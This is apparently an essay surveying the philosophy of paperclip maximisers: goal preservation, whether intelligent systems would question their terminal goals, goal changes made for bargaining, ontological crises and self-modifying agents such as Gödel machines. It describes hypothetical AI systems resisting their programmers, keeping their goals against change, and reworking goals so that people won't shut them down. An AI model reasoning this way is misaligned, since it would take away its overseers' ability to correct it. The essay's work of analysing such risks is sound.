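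Heylighen could reply that even estimating the results of one plan involves the frame problem, because there is no limit to what might affect them. The results of settling the strike might depend on the weather, an election or a quarrel between two managers. The system would certainly overlook some of these factors, but its estimates may not need to be exact. If they are never more than 10% out, it will always choose a plan worth 1,500 clips over one worth 1,000, because it will estimate the first at 1,350 or more and the second at 1,100 or less. It might choose wrongly between plans worth 1,500 and 1,450, but it would then make only 50 fewer clips.

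Consistent errors in one direction are more dangerous. A system that always overestimated what new factories would produce could go on building them for years. To avoid this, it would have to improve its estimates with experience, and get enough experience of factories before committing all its resources to them. The frame problem therefore limits how well a maximiser can do in unfamiliar circumstances, perhaps severely. But I don't see how it shows that a system needs several final goals to do well in familiar circumstances.

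The maximiser should also deal with an obstacle only when it expects to save more clips than it gives up by doing so, which means it has no reason to adopt the subgoal of removing every obstacle. Suppose a flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying 50,000 clips, an expected loss of 50. A wall to stop the flood is worth building if it means making 30 fewer clips. If the expected loss from nesting birds is half a clip a year, even planning against them would be a waste.

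The AI can also prepare for obstacles it hasn't thought of. A company with money in the bank can repair storm damage, replace a bankrupt supplier or hire a pest controller without having foreseen these problems. Money is useful to a limited planner partly because the planner doesn't know what it will need. The frame problem therefore makes some broad subgoals more attractive, though it is also a reason to doubt that a maximiser would foresee everything and never fail.

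### What the filter leaves out

A learned filter could still bring in values that compete with the terminal goal. Suppose it passes twenty plans out of a million. The best of the twenty would make 1,500 clips, but one of the rejected plans would have made 1,600. The system chooses by clips alone, but only from the plans the filter passes. If the filter never passes a certain kind of plan, the system will behave as though it had a rule against such plans.

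The filter may have rejected the better plan because similar plans usually fail. In that case, it works like a potential. It relies on a belief about what leads to clips, which the system can correct by occasionally trying a plan that the filter would reject. But the filter may instead have rejected the plan because the people whose writing it learned from would disapprove. It then works like a plain bonus, and more evidence about clips would make no difference.

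It may be hard to tell which of these has happened with a filter learned from human text. Such a filter would probably exclude a plan to defraud a steel dealer. Fraud often leads to lawsuits, which are bad for production, but people also think it is wrong, and their writing mixes the two reasons. Heylighen thinks this mixing of knowledge and values is why language models can focus on what is relevant. But the filter might then exclude fraud even when it would lead to more clips, in which case the system would not be maximising paperclips.

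Heylighen's factory example does not settle how strong these values are. He puts the probability that a language model would suggest using human flesh at zero, but allows that the model may have read commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. A system that cared only about clips might also leave out flesh, since a body contains just a few grams of iron. A better test would be a profitable plan that people disapprove of, and experiments would have to show how present agents behave in such cases.

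Heylighen's account of evolution suggests that many local values can serve a single standard. The selectors are proxies for fitness, and natural selection removed the animals whose selectors regularly misled them. A designer could choose a maximiser's selectors by how many paperclips they led to. But an animal does not check its taste for sweetness against its fitness before each meal, and Heylighen notes that it may eat a sweet fruit that is poisonous. A maximiser with thousands of similar selectors would find subgoals quickly, but it would also keep using some selectors after they had stopped leading to paperclips. It could limit the damage by keeping the paperclip count as its final standard and reviewing the selectors against it.

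### Between a thermostat and a maximiser

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) calls systems like this pseudo-agents, meaning machines that push towards a particular goal but are not utility maximisers. Exact maximisation takes too much computation, so every goal-directed thing that physically exists, including people, is at best a pseudo-agent.

Grace describes something like a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat with a better algorithm, then one that intelligently controls the windows. A system much further along keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. It is still not an exact maximiser, but it finds new means to its goal and takes the opportunities that are worth the resources they require. Any paperclip maximiser that someone could build would have to be a pseudo-agent of this kind.

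She contrasts it with weak pseudo-agents, which make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about or making themselves more consistent. One could reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would have little trouble with the frame problem, because it would react only to what its rules mention. But if the layout of the house changed, it would not work out a new route. A weak pseudo-agent for paperclips might run a factory very well for years but be unable to work out what to do when the steel ran out.

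A partly goal-directed system also won't necessarily become a better maximiser. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears, but prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are circular. The system notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value the two equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such repairs fail less often than they succeed, but says she does not know.

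Buyers also may not want the most goal-directed system available. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. A paperclip company might likewise choose a system that reliably orders wire over one that might buy a mine.

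## Would a system able to question its plans also question its terminal goal?

A system that buys a mine when it only had to order wire has considered what the wire was for. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that such a system has no clear reason to question only its subgoals. If it can question whether wire is worth ordering, it should also be able to question whether paperclips are worth making. It might decide that they aren't, and it would then no longer be a paperclip maximiser, however well it had managed its subgoals.

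### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal, from general intelligence, the broader ability that people have, which includes thinking about what goals to pursue. They say the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity switches between the two. It assumes general intelligence to explain how a machine could escape human control, and instrumental intelligence to explain why it might keep a goal as odd as making paperclips.

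Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, because different things become important as the battle changes. She may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon call the definition of a problem its frame, so the soldier works inside one frame while the general moves between many.

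An ordinary chess program works within the frame of chess moves, whereas Omohundro's chess robot has to leave that frame to think of protecting its power supply. But people who leave the frame sometimes find reasons to play badly or to stop. An adult may let a small child win so that they both enjoy the game, or may leave the board to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon ask why the robot should realise that it needs electricity to win but never that it ought to think about its goal, and they write that this line "seems to be arbitrary".

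Their examples do not quite show an agent questioning its terminal goal. The general gives up a battle to help win the war, but she never asks whether her side should win it. The adult lets the child win because he already wants the child to have a good time. Each drops one goal for another that matters more to them, as the maximiser does whenever it cancels an order for wire. To drop paperclips in this way, it would already have to care more about something else.

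Human ethics provides better evidence, because people do sometimes think about their deepest goals, change them and act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think a person brought up to care only about paperclips could do this too, and they expect a machine that far surpasses human thinking to be at least as capable of it. The human case shows that generally intelligent beings can change their goals, but not that their intelligence causes the change.

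The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that people change their goals because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. They try one after another until something feels right, and in the meantime other people can easily influence them. A machine that knew its final goal exactly would have no need to experiment. He thinks the nearest human equivalent may be a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

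### Fourteen thoughts about Go

Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of a real program that plays the board game Go. They list fourteen thoughts, and say the usual argument about AI risk requires the program to have four of them and lack the other ten.

The four considerations are all about winning: the program could rob a bank and bribe its opponent; it cannot win if someone turns it off; the more it dominates the world, the better its chances of achieving its goals; and it should kill all humans because that would improve its chances of winning.

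The other ten are mostly ethical. They include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination may involve suffering and violate people's rights, that stabbing a human hurts them and so should be avoided, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. It would be very strange if a program could plan a bank robbery but could not work out that stabbing people hurts them.

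Häggström replies that a thought can be accessible to a system in two ways. It is weakly accessible if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent Go program could consider anything that we can, so all fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, an intelligent system is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

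Whether the program should accept the ethical thoughts depends on what they mean. One is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, because the number of wins is among the things held equal. Häggström also considers a version in which killing everyone reduces the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The program might well agree with that and carry on, because its only goal is to win at Go.

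However, not all of the ten thoughts threaten the program's terminal goal. The program could believe that world domination may cause suffering without sharing any human value, because this is a claim about what would happen. It might also accept that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, since a player that keeps undoing its own work will win fewer games. The thought that some things are more important than winning at Go does threaten the goal, because the program would need a standard of importance other than winning to accept it.

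Müller and Cannon set out four ways in which an intelligent system might fail to change its goal. It might be unable to think about the goal, or it might be able to but never do so. It might think about the goal but never revise it, or revise it but never act on the new one. They reject all four because people sometimes do think about their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goal, since it could do whatever people can. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal, since an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often it would think about its goal, and suggests that this might depend on its design. But he expects it to revise its goal rarely or never, because of the standard it would use to judge a revision.

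### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximiser to evaluate whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its goal hasn't changed yet, so it would still compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching to preserving ecosystems would usually lead to fewer, so the maximiser would keep its present goal.

This is the goal-preservation argument, which Häggström takes from Omohundro and Bostrom. The system treats a change of goal like any other action, and rejects it for the same reason that it would reject a plan to melt down its machines. The argument doesn't depend on the system being attached to its goal or afraid of change.

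In 2016, Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter gave the argument a mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. The result depends on which utility function the system uses to judge the future. It should use its present one to calculate the expected utility of both keeping its goal and switching, even though it would no longer have that function after switching. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips, and it has enough steel for 1,000 clips or 2,000 staples. If it switched its goal to staples, it would make 2,000 staples and no clips, so by its present goal switching is worth nothing, while keeping the goal is worth 1,000 clips.

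A system that judged each future by the utility function it would have by then would reach the opposite conclusion. It would score keeping its goal at 1,000 and switching goals at 2,000, so it would switch. It could score higher still by adopting a function that gives a billion points to every possible outcome, and then it would have no reason to make anything. Everitt and his co-authors call such agents hedonistic and prove that they would modify themselves.

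They also describe agents that judge the future by their present utility function but do not realise that a new function would change what they do. Such a system would expect to make 1,000 clips whether or not it switched its goal to staples. It would therefore be indifferent, and might switch for a trivial reason, such as saving a little memory. A system has a reason to keep its goal only if it uses its present utility function and also foresees how a new one would change its behaviour.

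For a system that does both, keeping the goal is at least as good as switching under fairly simple conditions. If it keeps the goal, it will later choose whatever leads to the most clips, so switching to a goal of making staples could not lead to more. Switching may do equally well if the system would always take the same actions under either goal. For example, if it will never come across any zinc, it loses no clips by deleting the part of its utility function that deals with zinc clips.

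One of these conditions is that the system will be good at pursuing the goal it keeps. Suppose it is very bad at estimating how many clips a plan will produce but very accurate at estimating tonnes of wire. It might then make more clips if its terminal goal were to get wire instead. Changing its goal would be dangerous, but a limited maximiser might reasonably consider it if it could find no other solution.

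Häggström reports an objection from the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why such an intelligent system could not look beyond its narrow view, see that ecosystems really are more valuable than paperclips, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a system that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more fundamental measure, and then to pursue that.

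A goal can contain conditions of this kind. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a system whose utility function favours one outcome if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the system proves the conjecture, its behaviour may change completely, but its utility function stays the same.

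But Häggström's answer to Lindenfors could be used against any example, because whenever a paperclip maximiser changed its goal, we could say that its real goal had been something else. He admits that the answer is a little circular, since it assumes that an intelligent system can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending. The answer also would not reassure a factory owner much, because a system whose goal contained the extra condition might make clips for thirty years, exactly as a true maximiser would, and then stop when it found something worthier.

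### Dropping a goal before it can fail

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to the goal-preservation argument for a different reason. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, choosing your ends for good reasons. They say the argument can rely only on means-rationality, because the instrumental convergence thesis is about means. But they argue that abandoning a goal is not itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

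Suppose the maximiser orders wire all day on Monday and drops its goal at midnight. On Tuesday it orders no wire, but by then it doesn't want clips. It never neglects the means to its goal while it has that goal, so it seems to have made no mistake about means.

The natural reply is that it made its mistake at midnight, when it still wanted clips and could foresee that dropping the goal would mean fewer of them. If it had set a timer on Monday to cut off its factories' electricity on Tuesday, we would say it made a mistake on Monday, even though the factories kept running until the next day. Dropping the goal has the same effect on the number of clips as setting the timer.

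Someone who accepts the timing problem could answer that the power cut is different from dropping the goal. After the power cut, the system still has the goal of making clips but cannot achieve it. After it drops the goal, it makes no clips but doesn't fail at anything it is trying to do.

This difference matters only if the system's goal is about its own success. A paperclip maximiser wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, including on Tuesday, whether or not it will still want them then. If keeping this goal leads to 1,000 paperclips and dropping it leads to none, the goal it has at midnight gives it a reason to keep that goal. A system that wanted only to avoid failing at whatever goals it had at the time would have no such reason, and might even prefer to have no goals, because then it could never fail.

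The timing problem is more serious as an objection to claims about rational agents in general. Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires of someone who has an end and believes that a certain means is necessary for it. On the wide-scope view, it requires only that the person's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to comply: intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary.

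If you intend to catch the eight o'clock train and believe that you must leave by half past seven, but don't intend to, your intentions and belief conflict. You can resolve the conflict by deciding to leave on time, giving up on catching the train, or no longer believing that you need to leave so early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that changing the belief seems less rational than the other two. On this view, giving up on the train is acceptable, and an agent that drops a terminal goal also meets the requirement to intend whatever it believes its goals require.

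A maximiser has to satisfy a much stronger requirement, because the expected-utility formula ranks every action open to it, including dropping its goal. We can accept the wide-scope view, decline to call a switch to staples irrational, and still predict that the maximiser will keep its goal, because switching would lead to a low expected number of paperclips.

So the prediction depends on the system's goal covering what happens after the time at which the goal might change. The paperclip maximiser's goal does, because it has no deadline. A system whose only goal was to make as many clips as possible by midnight on Monday would have no reason to preserve that goal into Tuesday. The same is true of a purchasing department whose job ends in the evening, which is one advantage of giving it a short job.

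Another argument suggests that the tendency to preserve goals is fairly common. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what instrumentally rational agents would tend to do if their desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that preserve their desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. These are only biases, so some agents could still have good reason to change what they want.

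### When a new goal leads to more clips

The comparison between clips and staples also assumed that a change of goal affects the world only through the system's own later choices. Häggström gives a counterexample. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and look after a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden.

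The maximiser works out which answer leads to more paperclips, and rewrites its goal. This is consistent with the goal-preservation argument, because the maximiser still judges the change by its present goal. Rewriting that goal now leads to more paperclips because the captor will reward the change.

Häggström adds that the maximiser would obey under both classical accounts of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems it would not obey under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial account developed partly to make agents immune to this sort of blackmail. Others have less to gain by threatening an agent if they know it never gives in.

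A system may also want to change its goal even when it faces no threat, so that others will believe its promises. Miller and colleagues imagine a game in which Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the AI promises to reward her for playing Nice. Suppose it can make 100 more clips if she plays Nice, and her reward would use enough wire for 30. Once Alice has played Nice, the maximiser gains nothing by rewarding her, so it will keep the wire. Alice can predict this, so she plays Mean, and the maximiser gets none of the extra clips.

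Now suppose the maximiser visibly changes its utility function so that breaking this promise counts as badly as losing 50 clips. After Alice plays Nice, keeping the promise means losing 30 clips and breaking it would count as losing 50, so the maximiser will keep it. Alice can see this, so she plays Nice. The maximiser made the change to get more clips, and it ends up with 70 more than it would have had with its original goal.

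Threats work in a similar way. Miller and colleagues quote Omohundro's suggestion that a system might deter attackers by adding a term to its utility function that favours revenge even when revenge is costly. Omohundro also described two cases that don't involve bargaining. A system might already prefer its utility function to take a certain form, or the function might use so much memory that simplifying it would be worthwhile.

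According to Miller and colleagues, most changes of goal will require three conditions. The system must expect that changing its utility function will lead to better results as judged by the old one. It must care how other agents will treat it. Those agents must also be able to observe its utility function at least partly, since Alice has no reason to trust a change she can't see. Even then, the system may not need to change its goal, because it could leave the wire for Alice's reward with someone they both trust, or rely on its reputation for keeping promises.

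Reputation may not work well for a system that can rewrite itself, though. People normally keep some promises because they would lose others' trust by breaking them. Miller and colleagues point out that this system could break a promise and then regain trust by changing its utility function. It would therefore lose less by cheating, so others would have less reason to rely on its reputation.

Miller and colleagues think that how much of its original goal a system keeps depends on how powerful it is relative to others. A system far more powerful than everything around it would have no reason to change its goal for the sake of others. If it had a few powerful neighbours, it would probably make some changes. If it were competing to survive among many equally matched rivals, it might abandon almost all of its original goal for one better suited to influencing them.

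For this reason they distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal in any environment. The weak version holds only that the two can be combined in at least one environment. Their examples count against the strong version but not the weak one. A paperclip maximiser with no serious rivals could be very intelligent and keep its goal, but it might not keep that goal among rivals that could read its code.

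A change like the one in Alice's game serves the original goal, but the system will judge its next change by the new goal. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about a paperclip maximiser that first gives its programmers' desires as much weight as paperclips so that they won't turn it off. It then gives equal weight to the desires of the rest of humanity. After a long struggle with rival AIs from other parts of the universe, only a small part of its goal concerns paperclips.

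A series of goal changes can leave the system with fewer clips than it would have made by never changing, even if each change looks like an improvement at the time. Suppose it would make 1,000 clips if it kept its original goal. If it gives people's welfare the same weight as clips, its programmers will help it make 1,400 clips and provide 200 units of welfare. It makes this change because 1,400 clips are better than 1,000. By its new goal, this outcome is worth 1,400 + 200 = 1,600.

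It then finds a further change that would lead to 900 clips and 800 units of welfare. By its new goal this is worth 1,700, so it accepts, and ends up with 100 fewer clips than if it had never changed. A system that foresaw the second change would have compared 900 clips with 1,000 and refused the first. The maximiser therefore has a strong reason to look several changes ahead before making one, though it may not be able to predict what a later version of itself will choose.

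### Goals that a system has to learn

The goal-preservation argument also assumes that the system knows its present goal. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen considers a system that has to learn its goal because the goal is too complex to program in advance. He argues that such a system must in effect reason about its own goals. He also thinks this reasoning could turn out to be ethical, because there are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's, and a superintelligence would see this especially clearly.

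Even a goal as simple as maximising paperclips may require some learning, because it leaves open what counts as a paperclip. The maximiser would have to decide whether to count a plastic clip, one too small to hold paper, or one that it will melt down tomorrow. It can't settle this by working out which answer leads to the most paperclips, because the number of paperclips depends on the answer. If it chose whichever definition gave the highest count, it would make the same mistake as the hedonistic agents that choose an easy utility function and then do nothing.

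To work out what its goal is, the system could instead study its designers' notes, ask the designers, or look at examples of paperclips. It could do all this without asking whether the goal is worth having, just as a translator can work hard on what a sentence means without wondering whether it is true. If the right answer is whatever the designers meant, the system also has a fixed standard for judging any proposed revision, though that standard now partly serves as a terminal goal.

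Petersen's argument is more convincing when the goal is something like benefiting people, because working out what that means raises far more ethical questions than deciding whether a borderline object counts as a paperclip. The system has to consider what counts as a benefit, whose benefit matters, and what to do when people's interests conflict. It can't put these questions off until it knows its goal, because answering them is part of finding out what the goal is.

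The lack of sharp lines between agents also seems less likely to change a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser already counts all paperclips equally, whether it or a rival makes them. It might agree that the boundary between itself and its designers is blurred, but it could still care about their goals only as far as pursuing them led to paperclips. A system that cared about its own welfare might have more trouble explaining why it should ignore everyone else's.

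### Would moral knowledge make any difference?

Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that nobody, human or machine, can reason about which goals are better, because every goal is as good as any other. This would explain why even a generally intelligent system might keep its goal. But Müller and Cannon say that people who warn about AI would then have to admit that human extinction is a risk only by their own ethics, and that they could not discuss this with someone who welcomed extinction.

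Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about objective moral truths, yet he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day. The goal-preservation argument doesn't depend on such scepticism. Even if preserving ecosystems were objectively better than making paperclips, the maximiser would still judge each goal by how many paperclips it led to, unless the moral fact could somehow make it stop doing so.

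Häggström says this would require suitable forms of three disputed claims in moral philosophy to be true. The first, moral realism, is that an objectively true morality exists. The second, which he calls moral cognitivism, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is. The third, a strong form of moral internalism, is that any such agent that knows the true morality will act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it is true, but does not rule it out.

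If the first claim were false, the maximiser would have no objective moral truth to discover. If only the second were false, that truth would exist, but some very intelligent systems might never find it. If only the third were false, the maximiser might know that making paperclips was wrong and still keep making them.

The third claim is the hardest to accept for a maximiser. Müller and Cannon point out that philosophers have long disagreed about it. Kant held that greater rationality brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume denied this. Bostrom has said that Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action can support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis does not depend on it.

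Müller and Cannon question the assumption that a superintelligence could have moral insight without moral motivation. They also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all could still be dangerous. But a system that lacks moral motivation can still have other motivations. The paperclip maximiser chooses whatever leads to more paperclips, and that is enough to make it buy steel or resist its programmers.

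Internalism would also have to be true in a form strong enough to defeat this motive. Many people know that they ought to give more to charity and feel some inclination to do so, but spend the money on something else. If moral knowledge gave the maximiser only a slight inclination to stop making paperclips, it might likewise carry on. Häggström therefore states the claim in terms of what the agent would actually do.

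It is difficult to see why a system that follows the expected-utility formula exactly would be even slightly inclined to question its terminal goal, since new knowledge changes only the probabilities it assigns to outcomes. A paperclip maximiser could learn that paperclips have no objective value, or that its customers prefer staples, and it would still assign the same utility to an outcome with 1,000 paperclips.

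Someone who believes the third claim must therefore deny that such a system could have full moral knowledge. They could say that nobody could build it, or that it would understand moral words without really grasping what they mean. Müller and Cannon accept that some mathematical models of intelligence do not allow for revising goals. The best known is AIXI, an idealised agent that combines a general method of prediction with maximising a given reward. Müller and Cannon could say that AIXI is not generally intelligent because it cannot question its reward. But if general intelligence is defined to include questioning your goals, then it is true by definition that every generally intelligent system can do so, and a machine that doesn't meet the definition could still be extremely good at making paperclips.

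Moral knowledge might also change what the system maximises but leave it a maximiser. Häggström mentions a passage in which Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this morality would have strong moral reasons to turn matter into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so this system might be no safer for us than the paperclip maximiser.

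The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there are possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Suppose a system keeps revising its goal. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might also be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, or none, so that it would never stop revising. If making paperclips were not a goal it could settle on, a system might still make them for years because it had not yet thought about that goal for long enough to abandon it.

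## Can the terminal goal survive new knowledge and self-modification?

A paperclip maximiser could lose its goal by accident even if it has every reason to keep it. Learning more physics and rewriting its own code are useful subgoals, but they change the parts of the system that hold the terminal goal. A better theory of matter may not include the objects that the goal is defined in terms of, and a faster program may contain a mistake in the code that counts paperclips.

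### When carbon turns out to be something else

Suppose a maximiser's goal is to maximise the amount of diamond that exists. Its designers give it a model of the world in which everything is made of different kinds of indivisible atom. They define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, and the utility function counts these atoms. The system then studies physics to find more efficient ways to make diamond, and discovers that atoms have parts. Its new model is built from protons, neutrons and electrons, and carbon is no longer a basic object in it.

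If the system applies its old utility function to the new model, it counts no carbon atoms in any outcome. Every outcome has a utility of zero, so the system has no reason to choose one action over another. It could go back to planning with the old model, but it would lose the better predictions it studied physics to get.

This is an example of what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of its environment, and a crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new model in which its goal, defined in terms of the old one, has no clear meaning. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms.

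The goal-preservation argument doesn't help here because it requires the system to score the results of a goal change by its present goal, and the system can't use the old definition of diamond to score anything described in the new terms. The obvious translation, counting any atom with six protons as carbon, would include the roughly 1% of natural carbon atoms that have an extra neutron and so weigh more. If the old model identified carbon partly by its weight, the system might have as much reason to exclude these atoms as to include them.

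A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the system's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same whatever theory it holds. AIXI does this by maximising the signal in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. A diamond maximiser built this way might hold a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera instead of making diamonds.

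### Translating the goal

De Blanc proposes matching each state in the new model with the states in the old one that behave most like it. He uses simple models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. Chance can affect both the change of state and the observation.

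Suppose U₀(*o*) is the utility of an old state *o*, and φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability with which the translation matches a new state *s* to *o*. The utility of the new state is then

U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U₀(*o*), summed over every old state *o*.

To find φ, he adds a second translation, from the old model to the new one, and tries to make each model able to stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should be true in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. A computer search adjusts both translations to minimise the total mismatch. The search doesn't use the names of the states, so it doesn't matter that nothing in the new model is labelled "carbon".

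He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best result from ten searches, the translation matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matched the new second and fourth squares to the old second and third, and split the new middle square almost evenly between those two old squares. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as we would expect.

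This case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Suppose its goal had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right. No square in the longer corridor matches both distances. The same translation gives the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new third square about 0.5, so the agent would stand on the fourth, one step from the right end. If its designers had cared about the distance from the left, the agent would be in the wrong place, and neither model contains the information it would need to find this out.

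For the diamond maximiser, the method would probably count the heavier atoms as carbon, because they form the same bonds as the others. But de Blanc says the calculation is not practical for large models, and a model of all the particles in a diamond would be enormous. He calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the discussion. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, but a system that improves itself may well replace its camera.

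He suggests that programmers could specify a family of models and have the goal translated into all of them before turning the agent on. This would prevent a crisis as long as the agent never needed a model from outside the family, which is hard to guarantee for an agent meant to make discoveries.

The system could also keep its old model as a rougher description of the same world, just as chemists still talk about carbon although they know that atoms have parts. It would then need to use models at several levels of detail and move smoothly between them, which Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem. A paperclip maximiser would need this ability less urgently than a diamond maximiser, because we can usually recognise a paperclip without knowing what its smallest parts are.

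### The Gödel machine

Even if the goal still makes sense, the maximiser could damage it while rewriting its own program. The most cautious rule would be to make no change without a proof that the change serves the goal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical program that follows this rule.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms, the statements it can assume without proof, describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code. For each one, it tries to prove that switching now would lead to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. If it succeeds, the machine switches to the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof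 searcher.

The proof has to use the machine's current utility function, so the machine judges any change of goal by its present goal, as in the goal-preservation argument. The proof also has to show that switching now is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search for a rewrite, which stops the machine from settling too early for a small improvement when it might find a better one later.

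The machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of either choice. For example, it might easily prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the short time the change takes, without calculating how many clips the change will lead to.

The protection depends on the axioms being accurate. If they describe the hardware wrongly, a valid proof could lead to a harmful rewrite. In Schmidhuber's typical case, the utility function adds up a reward signal, which raises the same worry about manipulation as AIXI's reward channel. But the design allows any utility function that can be stated formally.

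The machine must also ignore any rewrite that it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of this kind that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there may be good rewrites that the machine can never make. People often adopt improvements on good evidence, though Schmidhuber says this limit should not worry us because humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. For example, an engineer who has tested a new ordering program on a million past orders can reasonably install it without a proof. The machine can reason about probabilities too, but it still has to prove that the new program's expected utility is higher, which could be much harder than testing the program.

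### Trusting a successor

The machine can prove that a faster subroutine is safe by working out what the subroutine does, but it can't do this for a much more capable successor, because a machine that could work out everything the successor would do would have little need to build it.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They call these tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to build one runs into a problem they call the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

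Suppose the maximiser takes an action only if it can prove that the action is good, meaning that it will not lead to fewer clips. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule but thinks faster. It might argue for building it like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is good.
2. If the axioms prove that an action is good, the action is good.
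3. So every action the successor takes will be good.

The maximiser can prove the first step by examining the successor's code. The second seems just as safe, since the maximiser already relies on the same axioms for everything it does. But Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this step in general. The theorem is that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □ standing for "it is provable that", Demski and Garrabrant write this as

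□(□P → P) → □P.

The maximiser can therefore prove the second step only for actions it can already prove good. If it could prove the step for every action, it could prove that every action was good, including melting down all its clips, and its proofs would be worthless. So a maximiser with reliable axioms cannot complete the argument, and its own rule forbids it from building the successor, even if the successor would be safe.

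The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true". If the system proved L, it could check that proof to prove that L is provable, and from these two results it could prove P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if L is provable, P is provable. Now suppose it can also prove that if P is provable, P is true. Then it can prove that if L is provable, P is true. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L and, by the earlier reasoning, can prove P.

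Schmidhuber's theorem that a Gödel machine's rewrites of itself are the best available assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. If they are, the machine cannot use them to prove their consistency. It can still approve a rewrite whose effects it can work out directly, but it would probably run into the Löbian obstacle if the proof depended on trusting whatever the new version might prove later.

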